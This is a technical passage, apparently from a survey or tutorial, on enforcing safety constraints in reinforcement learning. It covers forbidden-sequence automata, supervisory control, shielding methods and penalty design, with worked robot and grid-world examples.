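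Crochemore, Mignosi and Restivo (1998), in *Minimal Forbidden Words and Factor Automata*, turn this method into an automaton for forbidden strings. They prove that if no string on the list contains another, the automaton accepts exactly the sequences that contain no forbidden string. A list with both rr and lrr breaks this condition, but the designer can delete lrr, since every sequence that contains it also contains rr. Aho and Corasick's version can keep nested strings, because each state also includes the matches of the state at the end of its failure link. When their program reaches "she", for example, it also reports "he". A proof by de Queiroz (2026), checked in the proof assistant Isabelle, shows that the search reports every occurrence of a keyword and nothing else. A supervisor built on it therefore detects every forbidden string without blocking any legal action.

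The construction also limits the size of the automaton. Each live memory state corresponds to the beginning of a forbidden string, and the start state corresponds to the empty string. For forbidden strings $w_1, \dots, w_k$ with lengths $|w_i|$, this gives:

$$\text{live memory states} \leq 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} (|w_i| - 1)$$

For ll and rr, the bound is three states, the number used in the table above. For ten strings of five actions each, it is 41. A program that recorded the last four actions in full would have to distinguish 256 histories if the robot had four commands.

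### Product states and their cost

To learn under such a rule, the agent treats the environment state and the memory state as one product state. The next product state depends only on the current one and the action, so the task is an MDP again. The ban becomes an ordinary mask on the product state, so the masked updates for Q-learning and policy gradients apply unchanged. A neural network agent can take the memory state as an additional input.

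An agent that stores its values in a table has more of them to learn. On the 16-square grid with the ban on two moves right in a row, if the last move was not "right", all 60 state-action pairs are available. If it was, the robot cannot be in the left-hand column, and it has three permitted moves in each of the 11 non-goal squares outside that column. That adds 33 pairs, for a total of 93.

The agent has to visit every pair of environment state and memory state, and in ordinary Q-learning a move made in one memory state updates only the estimate for that memory state. The move would have had the same physical result in another memory state that allows it, so a program that knows the automaton could use each move to update the estimates for every memory state in which the move is legal.

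Chen avoids the larger table by keeping one set of Q-values for the environment alone, since it aims to find the unconstrained optimum. The automaton only filters actions during learning. This works only under certain conditions on the rule and the environment, which a later section examines.

Every additional automaton multiplies the number of possible product states. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) describes this growth as a notorious barrier to industrial use. Ten machines with five states each have about 10 million joint states, and ten separate automata for ten five-action strings would have the same number of possible combinations. A single automaton for the whole list needs only 41 states because the robot could reach only a tiny fraction of those combinations.

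### The supervisor and the events it cannot block

The supervisor that reads the actions and applies the mask comes from the control theory of discrete-event systems. These systems, such as factories and communication networks, change state when separate events occur, such as a machine finishing a job or breaking down. Ramadge and Wonham developed the theory in the early 1980s, against some resistance. Wonham and colleagues recall an anonymous reviewer declaring that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

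Formally, a supervisor is a function from the sequence of past actions to the set of actions permitted next. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) defines this set to always include the uncontrollable actions, which no supervisor can disable. The supervisor never chooses an action. Wonham and colleagues explain that the theory uses the word "supervisor" because a "controller" conventionally forces something to happen.

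A supervisor could satisfy almost any ban by disabling every action it controls. The goal in the theory is therefore to find the most permissive supervisor, which disables an action only when the ban requires it.

#### The controllability condition

Uncontrollable events can make a rule unenforceable. Let $K$ be the set of action sequences that the rule permits and $\overline{K}$ the set of all their beginnings, complete sequences included. Let $\Sigma_u$ be the set of uncontrollable events and $L(M)$ the set of sequences that can physically occur. Raman and colleagues take over a theorem from control theory, by which a supervisor that permits exactly the sequences in $\overline{K}$ exists if and only if:

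$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L(M) \subseteq \overline{K}$$

To check the condition, a designer confirms that every history that obeys the rule would still obey it after any uncontrollable event that could happen next. The designer can do this before training begins, and so can find a faulty rule before the robot moves.

Raman and colleagues give an example with two factory robots. Robot 1 carries items to a buffer that holds one item, and robot 2 takes them to a processing station. Robot 1 may deliver only when the buffer is empty, and each robot must deliver an item within five steps of picking it up. Suppose robot 1 picks up an item while the buffer is full, and then robot 2 breaks down. The buffer stays full, so robot 1 cannot deliver in time unless somebody repairs robot 2 quickly. The supervisor can neither prevent the breakdown nor force the repair, so the rule fails the condition.

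#### The largest enforceable part

When a supervisor cannot enforce a rule, it may still be able to enforce a stricter version that permits fewer sequences. If two such versions are enforceable, so is the version that permits everything either of them permits. So there is a single most permissive enforceable version, which control theorists call the supremal controllable sublanguage. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, show how to compute it by repeated pruning. The pruning ends after finitely many rounds if finite automata describe both the rule and the system.

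The faulty motor drive from Chen's example can show how this works. Suppose the drive sometimes continues a right turn into a second one without a command. The extra turn is uncontrollable, but it can happen only directly after a commanded right turn. The pruning then goes as follows:

1. In memory state R, the extra turn leads to V, and the supervisor cannot stop it. The program therefore marks R as unsafe.
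2. It checks whether an uncontrollable event leads from N or L to R or V. None does, so the pruning stops.
3. The supervisor disables every action that leads to R.

The largest enforceable part of the rule is thus a ban on all right turns. If the drive could jerk to the right at any time, an uncontrollable event would also lead from N to R. The program would then have to mark N, where every episode starts, so no supervisor could enforce any part of the rule.

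For the two factory robots, Raman and colleagues suggest that robot 1 should pick up an item only when the buffer is empty. They offer no formal analysis, and the solution seems incomplete. Robot 2 can also break down while carrying an item, and no restriction on robot 1 would then help robot 2 deliver on time.

This kind of check requires a model of when the uncontrollable events can occur. A ban that involves only controllable actions is easier to enforce, because Chen proves that the supervisor then needs only the automaton for the rule and no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

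The supervisor also has to detect the events that the rule depends on. If a wheel slips and turns the robot without any sensor detecting it, the memory state no longer matches what the robot did. Wonham and colleagues note that when some events are unobservable, a single most permissive supervisor need not exist.

### A pick-up and delivery experiment

Raman and colleagues tested supervised Q-learning on a task in which the grid robot collects three items and returns to its starting cell in as few steps as possible. The robot has to unload the items in the order 3, 2, 1. Because the last item loaded comes out first, it must collect them in the order 1, 2, 3. The environment state consists of the robot's position, its heading and a three-bit record of the items it has picked up. While the robot carries all three items, it can accidentally drop item 1, and no supervisor can prevent this.

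Two automata restrict the robot's actions. One enforces the ban on U-turns. The other applies after an accident, when the robot has to drop items 2 and 3 and then pick up items 1, 2 and 3 again in that order. Any action that departs from this sequence leads to the violation state. This second automaton needs six live memory states, one for normal operation and one before each of the five recovery actions. The recovery rule passes the controllability test because the accident can happen only while the robot carries all three items, and the recovery is over by the time it carries all three again.

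A third automaton, called a reward machine, sets the reward for each step:

| Progress | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| No item collected yet | −10 |
| Item 1 collected | −8 |
| Items 1 and 2 collected | −6 |
| All three collected in order | −1 |
| Items collected out of order | −20 |

The robot can therefore still collect the items in the wrong order, but it then receives a penalty at every later step. It cannot make a U-turn or skip part of the recovery.

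The agent learns a separate Q-function for each combination of memory states, which makes $|Q_s| \times |Q_h| \times |U|$ Q-functions, where $Q_s$, $Q_h$ and $U$ are the state sets of the recovery automaton, the U-turn automaton and the reward machine. Excluding violation states, the recovery automaton has six states and the U-turn automaton has three, so with the five reward levels above there are 90 Q-functions. Many of these are never used, because the recovery can begin only after the robot has collected all three items.

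After each action, all three automata make a transition, and the update uses the Q-function for the new combination of automaton states. Raman and colleagues write that the next action in the learning target must be permitted, but their pseudocode takes the maximum over all actions. Because every reward is negative, starting the estimates at zero would then cause the error described earlier for Q-learning targets without a mask.

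They trained the agent for 500,000 episodes of at most 60 steps, with a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The exploration rate $\epsilon$ started at 0.25 and fell by 5 per cent every 10,000 episodes, ending at 0.019. By then, the robot completed the task in about 95 per cent of episodes. With exploration switched off after training, it completed the task optimally every time, so the remaining failures came from exploratory moves.

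The experiment shows that an agent in a small grid can learn the best behaviour that the sequence rules permit. Raman and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that had no supervisor or with one that only received penalties, so the results don't show whether the supervisor made learning faster or slower.

They believed their paper was the first to connect supervisory control with reinforcement learning, but *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (2021) came before it and cites even earlier work combining the two. The field has remained small. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for State Avoidance in Discrete Event Systems* (2025) describes it as nascent and leaves the use of deep reinforcement learning to future research.

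### When no permitted action is left

A supervisor can enforce a rule perfectly and still leave the robot stuck. Take the same grid robot without its reverse gear, and let it drive into a dead-end corridor two cells wide. U-turns are banned, and a second mask blocks moves into walls. The robot has just driven forward to the end wall:

```
At the end wall        After a right turn

# # # #                # # # #
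# ^ . #                # . > #
# . . #                # . . #
# . . #                # . . #
```

Its options before and after the turn are:

| Command | At the end wall | After a right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | blocked by the end wall | blocked by the side wall |
| Left | blocked by the side wall | blocked by the end wall |
| Right | permitted | free of obstacles, but a U-turn |

At the end wall, a right turn is the only permitted action. After that turn, the robot has no permitted actions left, so it is deadlocked. A second right turn would take it back towards the exit, but the rule forbids it.

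With a reverse gear, the robot could escape by turning right, backing up one cell and turning right again. The rule allows this three-point turn because the backward move resets the memory. Raman and colleagues' robot has a reverse gear, so it could not get stuck this way. A robot without one would still be safe in a corridor three cells wide, since it could drive forward one cell between the two right turns. Whether the rule traps such a robot therefore depends on the layout of the building.

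In the narrow corridor, the robot is trapped well before it runs out of moves. Whichever way it turns, it faces a side wall and cannot drive forward to reset the memory. Its only legal move is to turn back, which takes it closer to the dead end. Masking the final right turn at the end wall would only cause the deadlock one step earlier, so the supervisor has to keep the robot out of the corridor.

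How a program treats collisions can also change the outcome. If a forward command into a wall is legal and leaves the robot where it is, as on Chen's grid, the automaton still registers an f and resets the memory. The robot could then turn right, bump into the side wall and turn right again. It would escape, but by colliding with a wall and effectively making a U-turn. A designer can prevent this by resetting the memory only when the robot moves.

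Chen points out that the actions of a deadlocked robot still meet the specification, because the episode ends before any violation. Control theory has a stronger requirement, which Ramadge and Wonham call nonblocking. Every sequence that can occur must be the beginning of some sequence that completes a task. This also rules out cases where the robot always has a permitted action but can never complete a task. For example, a robot at the end of a corridor one cell wide could turn right and left on the spot forever, with no way out.

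Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need modifications to cover this requirement, because they use marked states to indicate violations, whereas control theory usually uses them to indicate completed tasks. A designer who gives each rule its own supervisor faces a related risk. As Wonham and colleagues explain, supervisors working separately can conflict and together cause a deadlock, as the wall mask and the U-turn ban do here.

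In software, a deadlock can also corrupt learning. When every action is forbidden, a masked softmax picks one at random, as in the earlier example with three blocked commands. In Q-learning, the maximum over the permitted actions is undefined. If the program ends the episode there and counts the future value as zero, it may even make the deadlock attractive. With a penalty of 1 per move, a deadlock after two moves gives the robot a total penalty of 2 before discounting, while a ten-move route to the goal gives it 10.

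One remedy is to add an action that is always legal, as Hou and colleagues suggest. Here it could be stopping and calling for help, with a penalty large enough that the robot doesn't choose it to avoid a long route. The other remedy is to find the product states from which the robot can no longer reach its goal and block every move that leads into them. For the corridor, this means closing the entrance, which the program can do only if it has a map.

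## Deciding which actions are unsafe: written rules and shields

An operator can write a ban on U-turns as a short list of forbidden action sequences. A ban on collisions is harder to write, because the danger of driving forward depends on where the walls are, how fast the robot is going and what else is moving. A person or program has to turn "do not hit anything" into a list of forbidden actions for every state the robot may reach.

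### Rules that override exploratory moves

The simplest solution is to write rules by hand and have a program check them before each move. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) wrote such rules for five video games. Each rule pairs an action with the position of a nearby object. In Freeway, where the agent crosses a busy road, one rule forbids "up" when a car is close and directly above.

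Their method, safe epsilon-greedy, has two variants. Guided Exploration picks random actions only from those that break no rule, but it doesn't check the action with the highest estimate. Full Guidance checks that action too and replaces it with a random safe one if it breaks a rule. If every action breaks a rule, both variants pick any action at random. The agent always stores the action it performed.

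Nikonova and colleagues trained each agent for 25,000 episodes. The highest rewards during training were:

| Game | Deep Q-network | Guided Exploration | Full Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms-Pacman | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

The rules helped in every game, though a maximum score reflects luck as well as consistent skill. Nikonova and colleagues chose games where an agent has to stay safe to score well, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where safety and reward conflict.

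The agents also collided or died less often in all five games, but they still sometimes failed, and in some games the improvement was small. Nikonova and colleagues attribute this to rules that cover only the next step. In Ms-Pacman, for instance, the agent has to plan several moves ahead to avoid positions where death is inevitable.

### Why checking one step ahead is not enough

A robot that needs time to brake has the same problem. Suppose it is driving towards a wall and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. If it chooses speed $v$ now, it covers $v$ cells in this step, at least $v - 1$ in the next, and so on until it stops. The free cells it needs are:

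$$v + (v - 1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v+1)}{2}$$

Say the robot moved one cell in the last step, so it can now choose speed 0, 1 or 2, and there are two free cells between it and a wall. Speed 2 passes a one-step collision check because the robot moves two cells and doesn't reach the wall. But the robot is then right next to the wall, and the lowest speed it can choose next is 1. Speed 2 therefore needs three free cells, and choosing it with only two makes a collision certain.

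The faster the robot goes, the further ahead the program has to check. At speed 4, the robot needs ten free cells to stop. With only nine, it covers four, three and two cells and hits the wall on the fourth step, so a three-step check would miss the danger. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues make the same point in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) with a car that has to slow down long before it reaches the edge of a cliff.

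A designer could add a rule that speed 2 needs three free cells, but only after doing this calculation. Bends, other vehicles and a valve or motor that reacts slowly soon make the calculation too long to do by hand.

### How a program computes a shield

A shield is a mask or override that a program computes from a safety rule and a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea from formal verification, where researchers had used shields to keep finished systems within their specifications. The computation works backwards from the violations:

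1. The designer writes the safety rule as an automaton, like the one for U-turns, and describes in a second automaton what can happen after each action.
2. The program combines the two and marks every state that breaks the rule as losing.
3. It also marks every state in which each action could lead to a losing state.
4. It repeats step 3 until a round adds no new states.
5. In the remaining states, it permits only actions that cannot lead to a losing state.

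In symbols, let $L_0$ be the set of states that break the rule and $\text{Post}(g, a)$ the set of states that the model allows after action $a$ in state $g$. Each round computes:

$$L_{i+1} = L_i \cup \{\, g : \text{Post}(g, a) \cap L_i \neq \emptyset \ \text{for every action } a \,\}$$

Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game in which the environment may always respond in the worst way for the agent. The states outside the final losing set make up the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever.

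For the braking robot, a state consists of its last speed and the number of free cells ahead. With a top speed of 4, the program finds these losing states:

| Last speed | Free cells, losing in round 1 | Added in round 2 | Added in round 3 | Free cells needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

A fourth round adds nothing, so the program stops. If the robot's last speed was 1 and it has two free cells, choosing speed 2 would leave it with no free cells at speed 2. This is a losing state, so the shield blocks speed 2 and permits speeds 0 and 1.

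The computation also prevents deadlocks, such as the one in the narrow corridor, because a state with no permitted action counts as losing. Unless the robot starts in a losing state, it always has at least one permitted action.

#### A model with only the safety-relevant facts

The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot water tank. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

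Combining the rule with the model gives a game with 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. The agent's task is to save energy, but the model doesn't include the heater's energy use, which the agent learns from experience.

The model gives only ranges for the flows, so the shield has to allow for the worst case within them, and wider ranges make it block more. But Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, taking that action leaves a chance of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards.

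### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent's choice. Before the choice, it gives the agent a list of safe actions, which works as an ordinary action mask. After the choice, it lets a safe action through and replaces an unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues call the two designs preemptive and post-posed shielding.

A correcting shield also works with a finished policy that knows nothing about it. During training, however, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from a rejected action. Suppose the braking robot chooses speed 2 and the shield changes this to speed 1. The agent can store the reward for speed 1 as usual, since that is what it did. For speed 2, Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

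- The agent records a penalty. It learns to avoid speed 2 without hitting the wall, but nothing guarantees that its final policy excludes every unsafe action.
- The agent records the reward that speed 1 earned. It then has no reason to avoid speed 2, because choosing it has the same effect as choosing speed 1.

The shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield performs the first safe one and chooses an action itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. The agent can then update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

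The choice of replacement action affects performance too. Existing shields commonly pick a safe action at random or switch to a fixed fallback controller, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025). The paper's shield simulates the outcomes of the safe actions and uses them to adjust the Q-values. In grid worlds, even short predictions could be enough to identify the best path.

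A list is the more natural design for policy gradient methods, because a correcting shield causes the same mismatch as in the earlier case where the update ignores the mask.

### Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task. The times they report for computing a shield were all two seconds or less on a standard desktop computer.

In a 9×9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A 15×9 grid had a moving opponent instead of bombs. Only robots without a shield received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. Robots that submitted a single action or received such penalties settled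 on a worse path.

The second task was to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent obeyed both rules, but its score was no better than without the shield. In the water tank, all the agents found the best policy, but those with a shield found it much sooner.

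Shielding never lowered performance in these tests. However, the grid-world shields used an exact model of the environment, so those experiments don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

### When every action carries some risk

A shield that guards against the worst case can stop a robot from moving at all. Suppose the braking robot's brakes fail in 10 per cent of the steps in which it tries to slow down, and its speed stays the same. In the worst case, they fail every time. Every state in which the robot is moving is then a losing state, so the shield never lets it leave its starting cell.

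Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare probabilities instead. For each action, a program computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation, assuming that the agent makes the safest choices from then on. If the robot's last speed was 1 and it has three free cells, the values are:

| Choice | How a collision can happen | Probability |
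|---|---|---|
| Speed 0 | the brakes fail four times in a row | 0.0001 |
| Speed 1 | the brakes fail three times in a row | 0.001 |
| Speed 2 | the brakes fail in either of the next two steps | 0.19 |

The shield permits action $a$ if its risk $p(a)$ is not too large compared with that of the safest action:

$$\delta \cdot p(a) \leq \min_{a'} p(a')$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.002, so the robot may choose speed 0 or 1. With $\delta = 1$, it may choose only the safest action, and with $\delta = 0$ it may choose anything. The safest action always passes the test, so the shield never causes a deadlock.

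A relative limit has drawbacks. In a state where even the safest action has a risk of 0.5, a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ permits every action. The risk calculation also assumes that the agent will choose safely later, which an exploring agent may not do. Small risks also add up. If each decision has an independent 1 per cent risk of a violation, the probability of at least one violation in 100 decisions is 63 per cent.

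Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from observation in small mazes. The safety model left out which dots Pac-Man had already eaten, which reduced it from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$ in the largest maze. The shield used a ten-step lookahead.

In a 9×7 maze with one ghost, the agent won 84 per cent of its training games with the shield and 4 per cent without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score. The ghosts could encircle Pac-Man in ways that the shield could not detect in time by looking ten steps ahead. The braking robot has the same problem when the check covers fewer steps than the robot needs to stop.

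*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested probabilistic shields on a slippery path beside lava, with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Computing the shield while the robot moves

The shield for the largest Pac-Man maze took more than five hours to compute because the program had to examine every relevant state in advance. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed computing the shield while the agent operates, and only for states it may soon reach. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has no decision to make until the next junction. While it drives there, a program can work out where the other robots might be when it arrives and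 how risky each exit would be.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a longer study by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), applied the method to a two-player version of Snake. Computing a shield took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps, but the time grew exponentially with the horizon. With a 15-step shield during both training and testing, a simple Q-learning agent won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent without a shield.

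Könighofer and colleagues also removed the shield after training a deep Q-network that earned rewards for cutting off its opponent. It won 698 of 1,000 games, while an agent trained without a shield won 870. Penalizing the shielded agent for each blocked action during training raised its wins, but to no more than 776. With the shield on during testing, all these agents won between 906 and 925 games.

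Online shielding has no upper limit on computing time, so the robot may reach a junction before the computation finishes. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the agent can safely wait. A robot that needs several cells to stop would have to start braking before it knew whether the computation would finish in time.

### The permissibility approach

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, return to hand-written rules to avoid both the model and the computation. Their method blocks unsafe actions and actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy. It assumes that an unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest possible reward, so no unsafe action can be optimal either.

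In CartPole, an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Politowicz and colleagues classified a push as unsafe if the pole was already leaning by more than 3 degrees, was still falling, and the push would make it fall faster. The program replaced an unsafe push with a push in the other direction and credited the reward to the replacement. The agent learned to balance the pole within 200 episodes, while a standard deep Q-learning agent had not converged after 500.

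Their method also beat a shield like Alshiekh and colleagues', which they say learned poorly because it credited rewards to the rejected action. But Alshiekh and colleagues' own design also updates the performed action, so the comparison does not show that shields built from a safety game are generally worse.

Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their shield guarantees safety for only one step, and give the example of a vehicle that turns too late to overcome its momentum. In their lane-keeping test, the rule allows a margin for this by forbidding the car to steer further outwards once it is more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge. Whether that margin is enough depends on the car's speed and steering, so a designer who chooses it is still assuming something about how the car moves.

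### What the guarantee depends on

Every shield's guarantee depends on a model that contains all the transitions that matter for safety. The model doesn't have to be exact, and a shield for the worst case doesn't need probabilities. But if the model leaves out something that can happen, the shield may permit a fatal action. For example, if the model has perfect brakes, the shield permits speed 2 with three free cells because the model shows no risk of collision. With the unreliable brakes from the earlier example, the same choice leads to a collision 19 per cent of the time.

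Alshiekh and colleagues' shield guarantees safety only in environments that fit the model. If the robot observes something that the model rules out, the game counts as won from then on, and the shield stops blocking actions. A designer who wants protection after that has to add a fallback, such as an emergency stop.

The shield also depends on an accurate measurement of the robot's state. If a distance sensor reports three free cells when there are only two, the shield permits speed 2, which it should block. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) criticises shields that classify each action simply as safe or unsafe, because they ignore this uncertainty. Its shield uses noisy sensor readings to adjust the probabilities in the agent's policy.

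Designers often turn to reinforcement learning because they lack a good model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that needing a model is the main drawback of their method, but reply that some approximate model is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment. Without one, nobody can know which actions to forbid. This is convincing when a guarantee must hold from the first step. Chen's supervisor can do without a model only because its ban concerns the robot's own actions. Even the hand-written rules against collisions contain a small model, in the form of the distance at which a car counts as "close" or the width of a safety margin.

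The designer doesn't have to supply the whole model in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the transition probabilities from samples and computes the shield for the worst case within a set of plausible values. The shield guarantees the required level of safety with high confidence instead of certainty, and the agent's return improves with more samples. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of risk, but its guarantee depends on that estimate's accuracy, which is a particular concern early in training. A robot that has to collect the data itself also needs a safe way to do so before the shield is ready.

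## Penalising forbidden actions instead of blocking them

Masking an action requires identifying it as forbidden before the agent takes it, whereas penalising it only requires detecting the violation afterwards. A bumper switch, for example, can detect a collision without a model of the room. The drawback, as before, is that some violations have to happen first.

A program can penalise a forbidden action by subtracting from the reward or by adding a term to the learning loss that lowers the estimate for that action. It can also reject the action, apply a penalty and end the attempt. Some designers combine a penalty with projection, which replaces an unsafe continuous command with the nearest safe one.

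### Why silent rejection teaches little

Many machines already refuse dangerous commands. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, mention cleaning robots that turn away from obstacles and temperature monitors that keep a robot's motors below their heat limit. If the machine doesn't report the refusal, the agent only observes that it is still in the same state and has earned a reward of 0. For a rejected action $a^-$ in state $s$, the Q-learning target is then:

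$$Q(s, a^-) = 0 + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s, a)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rejected action has 99 per cent of the best action's value. With $\gamma = 0.999$, which some deep learning systems use, the difference is only 0.1 per cent.

Suppose the robot on the 16-square grid earns 1 for reaching square 15 and nothing otherwise. It is at square 14, directly to the left of the goal, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The correct Q-values are:

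| Move | Result | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Right | reaches the goal | 1 |
| Down | rejected at the border | 0.99 |
| Left | moves to square 13 | 0.98 |
| Up | moves to square 10 | 0.98 |

The rejected move ranks second, above two legal moves, because it wastes one step while a move away from the goal wastes two. These values are correct for the reward as defined, but they contain no information about danger. If there were a staircase below square 14 instead of a border, "down" would still be worth 0.99.

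A neural network's errors can easily hide a difference of 0.01. Before the agent has found the goal, there is no difference, because every estimate is close to 0 and a rejected action doesn't change that. Repeated attempts don't lower the return much either. A robot that tries "down" ten times before moving right still gets 90 per cent of the best return.

The simplest remedy is to penalise each rejected action. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the value of "down" to −0.1 + 0.99 = 0.89, which is below the value of every legal move. The penalty also works before the agent has found the goal, because the estimate for "down" becomes negative while the others are still close to 0.

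### An extra loss for rejected actions

Seurin and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and add a second term to the loss of a deep Q-network. Their method, DQN-F, requires the environment to report whether it accepted or rejected each action. If $\mathcal{V}_s$ is the set of valid actions in state $s$, the extra term, called the frontier loss, is:

$$J_F(Q) = Q(s, a^-) - \min_{a \in \mathcal{V}_s} \left[ Q(s, a) - m \right]$$

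The aim is to keep the estimate for every rejected action at least a margin $m$ below the lowest estimate for a valid one. Seurin and colleagues set $m$ to 0.1 for rewards between 0 and 1. Their program squares the amount by which an estimate breaks this rule and adds it to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.5. (Their pseudocode reverses the sign of the margin in the condition that activates the loss. As printed, the loss would start only when the rejected action was more than 0.1 above the lowest valid one.)

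At square 14, the lowest legal value is 0.98, so the frontier loss pushes the estimate for "down" towards 0.88. The ordinary loss still pulls it towards 0.99. If both terms are squared errors and the other estimates stay fixed, the estimate settles at about 0.95, which is below the estimates for all the legal moves.

Seurin and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that an optimal policy never takes a rejected action, because the action leaves the agent where it was. This places rejected actions below the best valid action, but not below every valid one, as the table shows. The rule ranks them below every valid action anyway, so the frontier loss deliberately distorts the Q-values. The distortion does no harm as long as the best valid action keeps the highest estimate.

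To find the lowest valid estimate, the program must know which actions are valid, but at each step the agent learns this only for the action it tries. Seurin and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the validity of every action from the state, correcting only the output for the action taken at each recorded step. A mistake by this classifier shifts some estimates, and later experience can shift them back. The same mistake in a mask would stop the agent from trying a useful action at all. In their tests, the classifier predicted poorly at first, but this did not hurt the agent.

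#### Tests in a maze and a text game

The first test used MiniGrid, a maze in which the agent has to reach a green exit within 200 steps. Seurin and colleagues gave the agent five copies of each of the three navigation commands (turn left, turn right and go forward), for a total of 15 actions. The colour of a room determined which three worked there. Over five random seeds, the ordinary deep Q-network reached the exit about 20 per cent of the time. It usually learned the commands for one room and then kept trying forbidden ones in the others. With the frontier loss, the agent made fewer forbidden attempts and succeeded more often.

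The second test was a game from TextWorld, in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types short commands. It had three rooms and seven objects, and pairing every verb with every object gave 46 commands, most of which made no sense in a given situation. Over nine seeds, the ordinary network solved the game about half the time and never found the reward in the other half. The frontier loss again reduced invalid commands and improved the results.

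Seurin and colleagues compared their method only with a network that received no signal when an action was rejected. They did not test a small negative reward, so the experiments show that the feedback is useful, but not that an extra loss is the best way to use it. In both tests, the environment blocked every forbidden action, so the attempts were harmless.

### How large a negative reward has to be

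When a machine rejects a forbidden action, the agent gains nothing from attempting it, so even a small penalty makes the attempt a bad choice. If nothing stops the action, its reward may exceed the penalty.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a task of four states. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe state, where the episode ends. The other leads to the goal in two moves. Every move is penalised by 1. If the move into the unsafe state is also penalised by only 1, the best policy is to go there at once, because the safe route has a total penalty of 2. The safe route becomes the better choice only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.

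The penalty must be larger if the safe route is unreliable. Suppose the last move to the goal succeeds one time in ten, and the agent otherwise stays where it is. The safe route then takes 11 moves on average, so even with a penalty of 10, the agent does better by entering the unsafe state.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose a general formula for the reward at unsafe states, which they call the Minmax penalty:

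$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\left\{ R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max}) \frac{D}{C} \right\}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards in the task, and $D$ is the longest expected time any policy takes to end an episode. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. In the four-state task, rewards lie between −1 and 0, $D$ is 2 and $C$ is 1, so the formula gives −2, the threshold found above. A reward below this value should make the best policy as safe as the environment allows.

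They also claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, whatever the task's rewards. This can't be true in general, because if the safe route is also the shortest, the agent takes it without any extra penalty. The formula also divides by zero if two routes to the goal are equally safe, because $C$ is defined using the smallest difference in safety between any two policies. The formula is more useful as a guide to what matters, namely how long the task can take and how much control the agent has.

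#### Comparing the best unsafe return with the worst safe one

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a penalty for deterministic environments. The paper defines an action as unsafe if it causes a violation or makes one unavoidable, for example by driving too fast to stop. Let $H$ be the largest number of steps from an unsafe action to the violation. After the violation, the agent receives a reward of $-C$ at every step forever, where $C$ is now a penalty, not the measure of control in the previous formula.

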